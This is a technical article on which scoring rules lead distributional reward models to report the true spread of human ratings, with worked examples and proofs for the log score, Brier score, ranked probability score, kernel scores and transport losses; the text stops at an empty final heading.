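# Which scoring rules make reward models report honest distributions over human judgments

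## Reward models that predict a distribution of ratings, and what honesty means for them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how people would judge the output of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Developers use it in place of human judges, who could never grade the huge number of texts that a language model produces during training. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes it in four steps. First, people rank several outputs of a language model. Second, developers combine the judgments where more than one person ranked the same output. Third, they use the results to build a reward model, which can score any output. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

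Most reward models output one number per response. A distributional reward model instead outputs the share of people who would give the response each rating on, say, a scale from 1 to 5. The accuracy of those shares depends partly on the loss, the penalty that training minimizes. Some losses are lowest when the model outputs the true shares, but others are lowest at different shares, and more training data doesn't fix this.

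### How the reward steers training, and what one number hides

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, set out the usual objective, in which the language model should maximise r(x, y) − β·KL. Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. The training algorithm samples responses, computes their rewards and shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. The KL term contains no information about human opinion, so at this stage the language model can learn what people like only through r.

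Developers can fit r to comparisons between two responses, or to ratings. A rating is one person's judgment of one response on an ordered scale, and that person is called a rater. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used ratings from a widely used dataset of the same name. They added a layer to a language model that turns its internal representation of a response into five numbers, for helpfulness and four other attributes, and trained it to minimise the squared difference from people's ratings. The best single answer under squared error is the mean, so squared error is said to *elicit* the mean.

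Suppose a response divides raters, so that 30% of all raters would give it a 1, 10% a 2, 5% a 3, 15% a 4 and 40% a 5. These shares, (0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40), are its true distribution. The mean is 3.25, which is close to 3, a rating that only 5% of raters would give. The median is 4, which only 15% would give. A bland response that 75% of raters would give a 3 and the rest a 4 also has a mean of 3.25. A scalar reward model that makes no mistakes would score the two responses identically, so RLHF would not favor either one.

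Split audiences like this are common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the individual helpfulness ratings behind HelpSteer2, the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of the responses. About 24% had both low and high ratings.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted rater disagreements by hand in *Diverging Preferences* and concluded that most reflect what individual people like, rather than carelessness that should be averaged away. In the HelpSteer2 disagreements they examined, differences in length played a part in 44%, errors in the responses in 24%, and prompts that left the task unclear in 22%. They also trained scalar models on the majority or averaged labels. One such model scored the two responses in a pair 1.57 points apart on average where raters agreed, and 1.34 points apart where some raters clearly preferred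 one response and some the other, so a reader could hardly tell from its scores that the second group of pairs was contested. Models of comparisons have a related weakness, even when they learn from the share of people on each side. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that disagreement then only shrinks the gap between two rewards, and a small gap can equally mean that everyone found the responses about equally good.

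### How a model outputs a distribution

The model usually produces this distribution with a softmax. It computes one unrestricted score for each rating category, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which yields positive numbers that sum to one. With scores of 1.79, 0.69, 0, 1.10 and 2.08, the exponentials are about 6, 2, 1, 3 and 8. Dividing by their sum, 20, gives the split response's distribution, up to rounding. The distribution the model outputs for an item is its *report*.

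A language model can produce a distribution over ratings without a new output layer. Developers often prompt a general-purpose model to grade a response, and call it an LLM judge. Before the judge writes its grade, it assigns a score to every possible next token, including the tokens for "1" to "5". *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) applies the softmax to those five scores alone. The result is a distribution over the five ratings, but the calculation doesn't ensure that it matches the spread of people's ratings.

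Other reward models fix the shape of the distribution in advance. Some output the mean and variance of a bell curve. For the split response, that curve would peak at 3.25, where the fewest ratings fall.

RLHF still needs a single reward for each response, and the standard way to get one is to take the mean of the reported distribution. Li and colleagues use six categories that combine helpfulness with harmlessness, with rewards from 1 for "helpful, harmless" to −3 for "not helpful, harmful". The reward for a response is the average of these values, weighted by the reported shares. If the reported shares are 90% for the top category and 10% for the next one, which is worth 0.5, the reward is 0.95. If the 10% is in the bottom category instead, the reward is 0.60.

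A developer who has the whole distribution can summarise it with something other than the mean. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues try the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, which penalises contested responses. That rule would give the split response about 2.56 and the bland one about 3.08. The gains they measured were small (from 57.64 to 57.80 on one benchmark, when choosing the best of 32 answers), so distributions are more useful for showing disagreement than for improving rankings. A distorted distribution can also distort the mean. If a loss led the model to put all its probability on the median, the split response's reward would rise from 3.25 to 4.

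### Ordered ratings and scoring rules

Ratings are ordinal, meaning that the categories have an order but the steps between them need not be equal. A move from 1 to 2 may matter more to people than a move from 4 to 5. Kook, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Deep and Interpretable Regression Models for Ordinal Outcomes*, observe that a list of category probabilities looks the same whether or not the categories have an order. The order enters through the *cumulative distribution*, which gives the share of ratings at or below each rating. For the split response, it runs 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60 and 1. The median is the first rating at which this share reaches one half, so finding it requires only the order. Computing the mean, 3.25, also requires assuming that the steps are equal.

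A *scoring rule* is a penalty S(p, i) that depends on a report p and one observed rating i. Smaller is better throughout. A simple example is the yes-or-no question of whether a randomly chosen rater will give the split response a 4 or a 5. The true share of raters who do is 0.55. Let the penalty be the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A report of 0.55 then gets a penalty of 0.2025 if the answer is yes and 0.3025 if it is no. The *expected score* weights these penalties by how often each occurs, which gives 0.55 × 0.2025 + 0.45 × 0.3025 = 0.2475. A bolder report of 0.90 gets a penalty of only 0.01 if the answer is yes but 0.81 if it is no, so its expected score is 0.37.

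Let q be the true distribution of ratings and S(p, q) the expected score of report p when ratings come from q, where lower scores are better. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026) give the standard definitions in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*. A rule is *proper* if S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and q, so that no report scores better on average than the true distribution. It is *strictly proper* if every other report scores worse on average.

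The difference between proper and strictly proper rules matters in practice. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) illustrate it with the zero–one loss in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*. This rule gives a score of 1 when the report falls on the wrong side of one half and 0 when it falls on the right side. In the yes-or-no example, reports of 0.51, 0.55 and 0.99 all have an expected score of 0.45. The truth ties for best, so the rule is proper, but training on it does not favor 0.55 over the other two reports. Some rules are not proper at all. If the score is the absolute gap between the report and the outcome instead of the squared gap, the truthful 0.55 has an expected score of 0.495, while an exaggerated report of 1 has a better expected score of 0.45.

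With five categories, the *Brier score* adds up the squared gaps over all of them, and lower is better. For the split response, the true distribution has an expected Brier score of 0.715, compared with 0.80 for giving each rating 20% and 1.20 for putting all the probability on 5. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so are cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and the ranked probability score, which compares cumulative distributions. But they treat the scale differently. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability that the model gave to the observed rating, so if somebody gives a 5, it doesn't matter whether the model put the remaining probability on 4 or on 1. This is the main reason designers of rating models look for losses that account for distance along the scale, and some of the losses they have found are not strictly proper.

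### What "honest" means here

This use of "honest" comes from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by reporting dishonestly. A human forecaster may announce something other than what they believe, but under a strictly proper rule they expect a worse score if they do.

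Hilfiker and colleagues note that the same logic applies to a statistical estimator, because the expected score is lowest exactly when the model's distribution equals the one that generated the data. Calling a reward model's report honest under some loss means only that the true distribution is the report with the lowest expected loss, which doesn't require the model to have beliefs or motives.

The definitions concern one item at a time, but a reward model has to handle millions of different responses. Waghmare and Ziegel state a theorem that extends the definitions to many items. With a strictly proper rule, the average penalty over all items is lowest if and only if the model reports the true distribution for practically every item. If the rule is not strictly proper, this fails for some data. The theorem needs just one rating per item. Because a model sees many similar jokes, it can in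 principle learn that a certain kind of joke splits people 30 to 40 between the ends of the scale, even if only one person rated each joke. How well this works with a finite set of jokes is a separate question.

### Three ways for a report to be wrong

A reward model can report the wrong distribution because a different distribution minimizes the loss, because the model had too little data or capacity to reach the minimum, or because the raters differ from the population. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise separates whose preferences a reward model captures from how reliably it can be estimated.

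No amount of data corrects an error caused by the loss. Under the plain-gap penalty above, a model trained on unlimited ratings of the split response would still report 1 when the true value is 0.55.

Scarce data cause a different kind of error, which shrinks as ratings accumulate. For each item, developers have a *histogram of ratings*, the share of each rating among the few people who happened to rate it. If three random raters score the split response, all three will give it a 4 or a 5 around 17% of the time, and a 1 or a 2 around 6% of the time, so nearly a quarter of such panels would show no sign of the split. Limited model capacity can also hide the split, as with the bell curve, which has only one peak.

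Unrepresentative raters are the hardest problem to detect from the data alone. If a company's raters would give the split response a 5 in 60% of cases, a strictly proper loss is lowest when the model reports 60%, regardless of how the wider public would rate it. HelpSteer2 drew on roughly 1,000 raters, all in the United States. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a more deliberate design for judging harm in AI-generated images, with about 32 ratings per item spread over 20 to 30 demographic groups.

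Filtering can have the same effect as a skewed pool. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues asked three people to rate each response and added two more raters if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. They then kept the three ratings most in agreement and dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose ratings still differed by more than two points. They did this because noisy ratings can confuse a scalar model, which is reasonable for their purpose. But three random ratings of the split response would differ by more than two points about 68% of the time, and the filter would either remove the response or leave ratings from only one camp. The unfiltered ratings that Zhang and colleagues later released are a better starting point for anyone who wants the distribution.

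The loss controls only the first of these errors, which arises when the wrong distribution minimizes the loss. Waghmare and Ziegel add that strictly proper rules behave differently on limited data, so the choice among them can still affect how fast a model learns, but it cannot supply missing ratings or change who gave the existing ones.

### How many people rate each item

The original HelpSteer dataset had one rater per response, and much preference data is similar. HelpSteer2 collected an average of 3.41 ratings per response. Datasets about offensive content, such as the three in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), tend to have somewhat more. A hundred raters per item is rare. *PluriHarms* (2026) reports judgments from 100 people on the same 150 prompts. For ChaosNLI, described in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language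 Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 464,500 judgments, 100 for each of 4,645 items.

| Dataset | What people judged | Scale | Raters per item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | responses | 5 levels | 1 | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | responses | 5 levels | 3 to 5 before filtering | Wang and colleagues |
| SummEval | summaries | 5 levels | 3 experts | Lyu and colleagues |
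| HelpSteer3 (code) | pairs of responses | 6 levels | 3 | Lyu and colleagues |
| MultiPref | pairs of responses | 5 levels | 4 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Offensive Language | short texts | 3 levels | about 4 | *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* |
| Toxicity | short texts | 5 levels | 5 for most items | *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* |
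| Hate Speech | short texts | 3 levels | about 11 | *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* |
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 5 levels | about 32 | *Whose View of Safety?* |
| PluriHarms | prompts | 0 to 100 | 100 | *PluriHarms* |
| ChaosNLI | inferences between sentences | 2 or 3 unordered categories | 100 | Nie and colleagues |

How closely a reported distribution can be checked depends on the number of raters. With three raters, the observed share of 5s for the split response has a standard error of 28 percentage points around the true 40%. With 100 raters, the standard error is 5 points. ChaosNLI, the usual choice for such checks, does not contain ratings. Most of its items ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and these answers have no order that a loss could use to measure distance. Two thirds of the items were also chosen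 because an earlier panel of five had split three to two, so they overstate how often people disagree.

ChaosNLI shows how much a small panel's ratings can differ from a larger one's. One item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones and asks whether it follows that she is listening to music. Three of the original five raters said it does, but 93 of the 100 later raters said it might or might not. If only 7% of people think it follows, a panel of five would produce three such answers about 0.3% of the time. This could still be a fluke, because Nie and colleagues chose items from a pool of about 10,000 on the basis that the original panel had split. Or the two groups may have understood the question differently.

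## Proofs that cross-entropy and the ranked probability score reward the true distribution

Cross-entropy, the Brier score and the ranked probability score (RPS) are strictly proper, and the proofs are short. Each proof subtracts the expected score of reporting the true distribution q from the expected score of reporting an arbitrary distribution p. The difference is the *excess*, the average extra loss from reporting p instead of q. A rule is strictly proper if the excess is positive for every p other than q.

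### The log score

When a rater gives rating i, the log score of report p is −log pᵢ. Raters give rating i with probability qᵢ, so the expected score of p is −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, and that of the truth is −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

excess = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the report. It cannot be negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = pᵢ/qᵢ, multiply by qᵢ and add over the ratings that some raters give. The result is Σ qᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ − 1 ≤ 0. The left side is minus the excess, and it reaches zero only if pᵢ = qᵢ for every rating.

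For the split response, whose true distribution is (0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40), an honest report has an expected log score of about 1.39 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A report that gives each rating 20% scores 1.61, which is 0.22 worse. A report that puts all its probability on 4 has an infinite expected score, because 85% of raters would give a different rating.

The order of the two distributions matters. Waghmare and Ziegel put the truth first, as above. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl print the formula with the report first in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (2013). A developer who copied that version would get an infinite loss whenever the model gave some probability to a rating missing from the histogram. With three raters and five possible ratings, at least two ratings are always missing.

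### The Brier score and the RPS

Both of these scores add up squared gaps, so the same proof applies to both. If an event happens with probability π and the report gives it probability a, the expected squared gap is (a − π)² + π(1 − π). The second term doesn't depend on a, so the expected squared gap is smallest when a = π. In the earlier yes-or-no example, where π was 0.55, a report of 0.90 had an expected score of 0.37, which is 0.35² + 0.2475.

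The Brier score applies this to each rating separately, so its excess is Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)². The RPS applies it to four yes-or-no questions instead: whether the rating is 1, whether it is 2 or lower, 3 or lower, and 4 or lower. Write P₁ to P₄ for the model's cumulative probabilities and Q₁ to Q₄ for the true ones. The RPS is the sum of the four squared gaps, and its excess is

(P₁ − Q₁)² + (P₂ − Q₂)² + (P₃ − Q₃)² + (P₄ − Q₄)².

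This is zero only if all four cumulative values are right. The individual shares are the differences between successive cumulative values, so every share must then be right too.

The true cumulative values for the split response are 0.30, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60. An honest report has an expected RPS of 0.21 + 0.24 + 0.2475 + 0.24 = 0.9375. A report that puts all probability on 4 has cumulative values of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their squared differences from the true values add 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.2025 + 0.16 to the honest score, for a total of 1.55. Many papers divide the RPS by the number of thresholds, which would make the honest score 0.234 but would not change which report scores best.

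Kook and colleagues use the same sum of Brier scores to prove that the RPS is proper, but they wrongly add that it is not strictly proper because individual probabilities can be swapped without changing the total. If a model swaps the split response's shares for 1 and 2, P₁ falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and the expected score rises by 0.04. Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026) call the RPS strictly proper in *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* and credit the result to a 1969 paper by Murphy.

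### Cross-entropy at each threshold

The squared gap is not the only strictly proper score for a yes-or-no question. Dimitriadis and colleagues list the binary log score beside it, and a developer can use that at each threshold instead. The loss is then

−Σₖ [Yₖ log Pₖ + (1 − Yₖ) log(1 − Pₖ)],

where Yₖ is 1 if the observed rating is k or lower and 0 otherwise. The excess is a sum of four binary Kullback–Leibler divergences, one for each threshold. As with the RPS, it vanishes only when every cumulative value is correct, so this loss is strictly proper too. The honest expected score for the split response is about 2.65 nats.

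The loss has several names. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation for the software library scoringrules, calls it the Ranked Logarithmic Score. Forecasters also call the log score the ignorance score, and *Generalization of the Ignorance Score* describes a ranked version. *Extreme-value forest fire prediction* (2026) computes the loss from an ordinary softmax by adding category probabilities, so a developer can use the loss without changing the model.

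Other networks output each threshold probability separately. *Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression* (2025) trains two such designs on the share of annotators whose ratings are above each threshold. The true probability is still the best output at each threshold. But unlike a softmax, these networks can imply a negative probability for a rating unless the design forces the outputs into order. For example, an imperfect model may give "2 or lower" less probability than "1", which makes the implied probability of 2 negative.

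### The squared earth mover's distance is the RPS

Some machine-learning papers use the RPS under another name. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. On an evenly spaced scale, it equals Σ |Pₖ − Tₖ|, where T is the target's cumulative distribution, because |Pₖ − Tₖ| is the net probability that must cross threshold k.

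*Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Hou, Yu and Samaras, 2016) trains image classifiers with the loss Σ (Pₖ − Tₖ)². When the target is one observed rating, Tₖ is 0 below that rating and 1 from it upwards, so the loss equals the RPS, which Epstein published for weather forecasts in 1969. The paper's sum also includes the last category, which adds zero because both cumulative values are 1 there. *PHUDGE* (2024) uses the same loss to train a language-model judge that grades from 1 to 5.

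The name is misleading, because the loss squares the gaps before adding them. If one rater gives the split response a 1, the earth mover's distance from the honest report is 2.25, its square is 5.06, and the RPS is 1.31. Of the three, only the RPS has the property proved above.

The proof also fails if the loss is square-rooted. *NIMA* (2017), a model of image-quality ratings, uses the Euclidean distance between cumulative distributions as its loss, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences. When the loss is computed against one rating at a time, the honest report for the split response has an expected loss of 0.959, but reporting (0.25, 0.10, 0.05, 0.18, 0.42) lowers it to 0.952. The distortion shrinks as the number of raters grows, because the histogram of their ratings approaches the true distribution.

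### Scoring raters one by one or all together

When a response has several ratings, a developer can score the report against each rating and average the scores, or score it once against the histogram of ratings. For cross-entropy, both methods give the same result, because −Σ hᵢ log pᵢ, where hᵢ is the share of raters who gave rating i, is the average log score over the raters.

Averaging the RPS over individual ratings gives a different number from scoring the report against their histogram, but the training signal is the same. Suppose three raters give the split response a 1, a 5 and another 5. The honest report has an average RPS of 0.979 over the three ratings, and its squared cumulative gaps from the histogram add up to 0.090. The difference, 8/9, is the variation among the raters, and it is the same for every possible report. Both methods therefore have the same gradient and the same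 minimum.

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues prove this in general. They call a distance between distributions *k-proper* if its expected value against a histogram of k independent ratings is lowest at the true distribution. Any distance that is the excess of a proper scoring rule is k-proper for every k, because it differs from the average score only by a term that doesn't depend on the report. The argument holds even if the raters influence one another, as long as each rating on its own follows the true distribution.

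The guarantee applies to the loss averaged over all the panels that might have rated the item. For the one panel that did, the loss is lowest when the model reports the histogram of that panel's ratings, and a model with enough capacity to memorise its training data could reproduce that histogram.

The two methods can give different results if the number of raters depends on what the first ones said, as with the extra raters in HelpSteer2. For the split response, the average histogram before filtering would contain 28.6% 1s instead of 30%, because each rating counts for less in panels with extra raters, and those are the panels where people disagreed most. Adding up the penalties rating by rating, without dividing by the number of raters, avoids this.

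### How the scores treat wrong reports

The same report is best under all these losses, but they penalize other reports by different amounts. Suppose a rater gives a 5 and the model put 40% on 5. The log score is 0.92 wherever the other 60% went, but the RPS is 0.36 if it all went to 4 and 1.44 if it all went to 1.

The log score is called *local* because it depends only on the probability of the rating the rater gave. *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (2020) cites a 1979 result by Bernardo that no other scoring rule is both proper and local. A strictly proper loss that is sensitive to distance must therefore also depend on the probabilities of ratings the rater did not give.

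This has a side effect that Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, considers a flaw. On a three-point scale where the rater gives the middle rating, a report of (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) has a normalised RPS of 0.09, and (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) has 0.1025. The first report scores better, since lower is better, even though it gave the observed rating less probability. Galdran proposes squaring the sum of the absolute cumulative gaps instead, which reverses the ranking in this example.

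But the remedy makes the score improper. For the split response, before normalisation, an honest report has an expected score of 3.58, while certainty on 3 gets a better score, 3.05, although only 5% of raters would give a 3. Galdran proposed the score for evaluating medical image classifiers, and in those tests it picked out serious errors slightly better than the RPS did. If it were used to train a distributional reward model, the model's reports would hide the disagreement they are supposed to show. The RPS favours symmetric reports on a single rating, but this does not hide disagreement because the effect averages out over raters.

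Whether forecasters should prefer a local score is an old dispute among them. For training, the gradients matter more. Write zⱼ for the score that goes into the softmax for rating j. Training lowers the scores with positive gradients and raises those with negative ones. Under the log score, the gradient for zⱼ is pⱼ − 1 for the observed rating and pⱼ for the rest. Under the RPS it is

2pⱼ Σₖ (Pₖ − Yₖ)(1[j ≤ k] − Pₖ),

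where 1[j ≤ k] is 1 if j is at most k and 0 otherwise. Consider a model that is confidently wrong, with 96% on 1 and 1% on each other rating, when the rater gives a 5:

| Rating | Reported probability | Log score gradient | RPS gradient | Threshold cross-entropy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 3.84 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.54 |
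| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.06 | −1.04 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.08 | −2.04 |

The log score raises only the score for 5 and treats 4 no better than 2. The RPS also raises the scores of neighbouring ratings, especially 4. But the factor pⱼ in front of the sum makes its gradients small. As the probability of the observed rating approaches zero, so does the gradient for that rating, even though the penalty is close to its maximum of 4. A model that starts out badly wrong may therefore learn slowly under the RPS. The log score has no maximum, and its gradient there stays near −1. Threshold-wise cross-entropy combines a strong gradient with sensitivity to distance, so it is attractive in theory, though its gradients can be large enough to need limiting.

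### When the model cannot report the truth

These differences matter mainly because models have limited capacity and data, which in practice keeps them from reaching the true distribution. Which achievable report is best then depends on the loss. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank the same two imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data.

Relative to other errors, cross-entropy penalizes errors about rare ratings more heavily than the ranked probability score (RPS) does. Suppose 1% of raters would call a response dangerous and the model reports 0.1%, while on another question the true share is 50% and the model reports 45%. The excess cross-entropy is 0.014 for the first error and 0.005 for the second, so the first penalty is nearly three times the second. Under the RPS, which Haas and colleagues note is the Brier score when there are two categories,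 the excess is 0.00008 for the first error and 0.0025 for the second, so the first penalty is about one-thirtieth of the second. A developer who cares about small minorities of alarmed raters has a good reason to use cross-entropy.

The choice of loss can also change the reward when a model is too rigid to represent the true distribution. For example, a model might be able to output only binomial distributions, such as the number of heads in four tosses of a weighted coin, with 0 to 4 heads relabelled as ratings 1 to 5. These distributions never have peaks at both ends, so the model cannot represent the split response. Training it on the log score gives the correct mean of 3.25, while training it on the RPS gives a mean of about 3.46. Both losses reward the true distribution, but here the rewards they produce differ by about a fifth of a point.

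Real designs have similar limits. The simplest models that Kook and colleagues describe use one set of cut points for all items, and each item only shifts the whole set up or down. No such model can fit both the split response and the bland one, which three quarters of raters would give a 3.

The two-peaked distribution of the split response is the only report with the lowest expected RPS, so the minimum is not biased towards a single peak. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) states, citing earlier work, that ordinal losses such as the squared earth mover's distance inherently have this bias, and it recommends cross-entropy for measuring uncertainty. The bias could well appear in a model that is too rigid or has not finished training, because in the example above each 5 also raises the scores for 2, 3 and 4. Experiments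 are needed to measure how large the effect is.

### Categories that do not lie on a line

Some judgments have more structure than a scale. People might choose the main fault of a response from a list, where two of the faults are close relatives and a third is quite different. Kernel scores, also called energy scores when the cost is a power of ordinary distance, extend the RPS to such cases. Let c(i, j) be the cost of confusing category i with category j, the same in both directions. The score of report p when a rater chooses y is

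S(p, y) = E c(X, y) − ½ E c(X, X′),

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the report. The first term penalises probability far from the observed category. The second gives credit for spread. Without it, a model could often do better by exaggerating its confidence.

The excess is −½ Σᵢⱼ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(pⱼ − qⱼ) c(i, j). The differences pᵢ − qᵢ always add up to zero, which gives Hilfiker and colleagues' condition for a finite set of categories. The score is strictly proper if and only if Σᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ c(i, j) is negative for every list of numbers x that adds up to zero and is not all zeros. If this double sum is never positive but is zero for some such x, the score is proper but not strictly proper.

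When c(i, j) = |i − j|, the kernel score is the RPS, because |i − j| counts the thresholds between i and j. The excess is then the sum, over thresholds, of the squared gaps between cumulative probabilities. The expected RPS of an honest report is half the average difference between two random raters' ratings. Two people rating the split response would differ by 1.875 points on average. Setting c(i, j) = 1 for every pair of different categories gives half the Brier score.

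The steps of the scale do not have to be equal. If moving from 1 to 2 matters three times as much as moving from 4 to 5, the developer can multiply the squared gap at the first threshold by three, and the score stays strictly proper as long as every weight is positive. But the score is not strictly proper if the distance is squared. With c(i, j) = (i − j)², the excess is the squared difference between the reported and true means. The split and bland responses both have a mean of 3.25, so reporting either distribution would earn the same score.

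For categories joined in a graph, setting c(i, j) to the number of steps between i and j can make the score improper. For example, if two categories are each linked to the same three others and there are no other links, the sum in the condition can be positive. Hilfiker and colleagues' Resistance score avoids this problem by treating every link as a one-ohm resistor and setting c(i, j) to the electrical resistance between i and j. They prove that the score is strictly proper on any connected graph. On a simple chain of categories it equals the RPS, and when every category links to every other it is a multiple of the Brier score.

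For example, suppose people say whether the main fault of a response is a factual error, a reasoning error or unsafe advice, and these labels are arranged in a tree. The two kinds of error hang from a node called "incorrect", which is linked to the root, and "unsafe advice" hangs directly from the root. On a tree, the resistance between two labels is the number of steps between them, so the two kinds of error are 2 apart and each is 3 from "unsafe advice".

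If a rater chooses "factual error", a report split evenly between factual and reasoning errors has a Resistance score of 0.5, while one split evenly between "factual error" and "unsafe" has a score of 0.75, where lower is better. The log score and the Brier score rate the two reports equally. If the true shares are 40% factual error, 25% reasoning error and 35% unsafe, an honest report has an expected Resistance score of about 0.88, compared with 1.55 for a report that puts all its probability on "factual error". If the developer used only the average distance to the observed category, the honest report would have an expected score of 1.765 and would do worse than the falsely certain report, which would still have 1.55.

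Hilfiker and colleagues also define a Diffusion score, which spreads the gap between report and outcome along the links for a chosen time before squaring it. At time zero it is the Brier score. As the time increases, the score penalizes errors within a tightly linked cluster less. It is strictly proper at every finite time, but at long times this penalty can be too small to guide training.

Hierarchical cross-entropy is another scoring rule for categories arranged in a tree. It adds up a weighted log score for each branch on the path from the root to the chosen category, with more weight on the branches near the root. Earlier work had shown that it is proper, and Hilfiker and colleagues prove that it is strictly proper.

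## Proofs of what transport and distance-weighted losses make a model report

Like the RPS, transport losses account for distance along the scale, but they do not reward reporting the true distribution when ratings are scarce. If each item has one rating, the best report under any transport loss puts all its probability on a single category, however much people disagree. This matters in practice because Li and colleagues trained their distributional preference reward model with a transport loss.

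### One rating per item

A transport loss generalises the earth mover's distance by allowing any cost c(i, j) for moving a unit of probability from rating i to rating j. The loss is the lowest total cost of moving the predicted distribution p onto the target distribution. When the target is one observed rating y, the only possible plan is to move all the probability to y, so the loss is Σ pᵢ c(i, y).

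Averaging the loss over the people who might rate the item gives Σ pᵢCᵢ, where Cᵢ = Σⱼ qⱼ c(i, j) is the average cost between rating i and a random rater's rating. The report affects only the weights pᵢ. A weighted average of fixed numbers cannot be lower than the smallest of them, so whatever the costs are, the best report puts all its probability on the rating with the smallest Cᵢ. If two ratings tie for the smallest, any mixture of them does equally well.

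Wasserstein-1 is the earth mover's distance, with c(i, j) = |i − j|. For the split response, whose true distribution is (0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40), the average distances from ratings 1 to 5 are 2.25, 1.85, 1.65, 1.55 and 1.75. Reporting certainty on 4 therefore has an expected loss of 1.55, while the honest report has 1.875. Certainty on 4 minimizes the loss because 4 is the median, the point with the smallest average distance to the raters. The split response then gets a reward of 4, and the bland response, whose median is 3, gets a reward of 3. The loss was supposed to reveal disagreement, but it would create a one-point gap between two responses with the same mean.

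With other costs, the best report still puts all its probability on one rating, but the rating can change. With squared distance, the best report for the split response puts it all on 3, the rating nearest the mean. With the same cost for every pair of different ratings, it puts it all on 5, the most common rating. The response's reward could be 3, 4 or 5, depending on a choice of costs that is unrelated to the raters' judgments.

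Training moves a softmax steadily toward certainty, though it never gets there exactly. The average gradient for the score of rating j is pⱼ(Cⱼ − Σ pᵢCᵢ), so training raises the score of every rating whose Cⱼ is below the report's current average, Σ pᵢCᵢ. As probability shifts toward those ratings, the average falls until only the median is below it. If training stopped early, the model would still report some spread, but the amount would depend on the length of training as well as on the raters.

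Castagnos, Mihelich and Dognin (2022), in *A simple log-based loss function for ordinal text classification*, tried the loss Σ pᵢ|i − y| and found that training did not converge to a desirable solution, so they penalized errors more strongly. The proof suggests another explanation, that the loss has its minimum in the wrong place.

### Repairing the score afterwards

*Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2019) describes a way to make almost any scoring rule proper. The modified rule gives each report p the penalty that the original rule would give p*, the report with the lowest expected penalty if p were the truth. Nobody can gain by misreporting, because an honest report already receives the lowest expected penalty possible under the original rule.

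For Wasserstein-1, p* puts all its probability on the median of p, so the repaired score is the distance between the report's median and the observed rating. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because for the split response every report with a median of 4 has the same expected score as the true distribution. For a yes-or-no question, the same repair turns the absolute gap into the zero–one loss.

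The repair preserves more information for some related losses. Brehmer and Gneiting study the sum of |Pₖ − Yₖ|ᵃ over thresholds, where Pₖ is the reported cumulative probability and Yₖ is 1 if the observed rating is k or lower. An exponent a of 1 gives Wasserstein-1 and an exponent of 2 gives the RPS. For exponents above 1, they show that the best cumulative value is

1 / (1 + ((1 − Qₖ)/Qₖ)^(1/(a−1))),

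where Qₖ is the true one. With an exponent of 1.5, the best report for the split response is about (0.16, 0.15, 0.09, 0.29, 0.31), which halves the share of 1s. With an exponent of 3, it is about (0.40, 0.05, 0.03, 0.08, 0.45), which exaggerates the split. But each truth has its own best report, so a developer can invert the formula and recover the true distribution. Certainty on the median cannot be inverted in this way.

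### Several ratings per item

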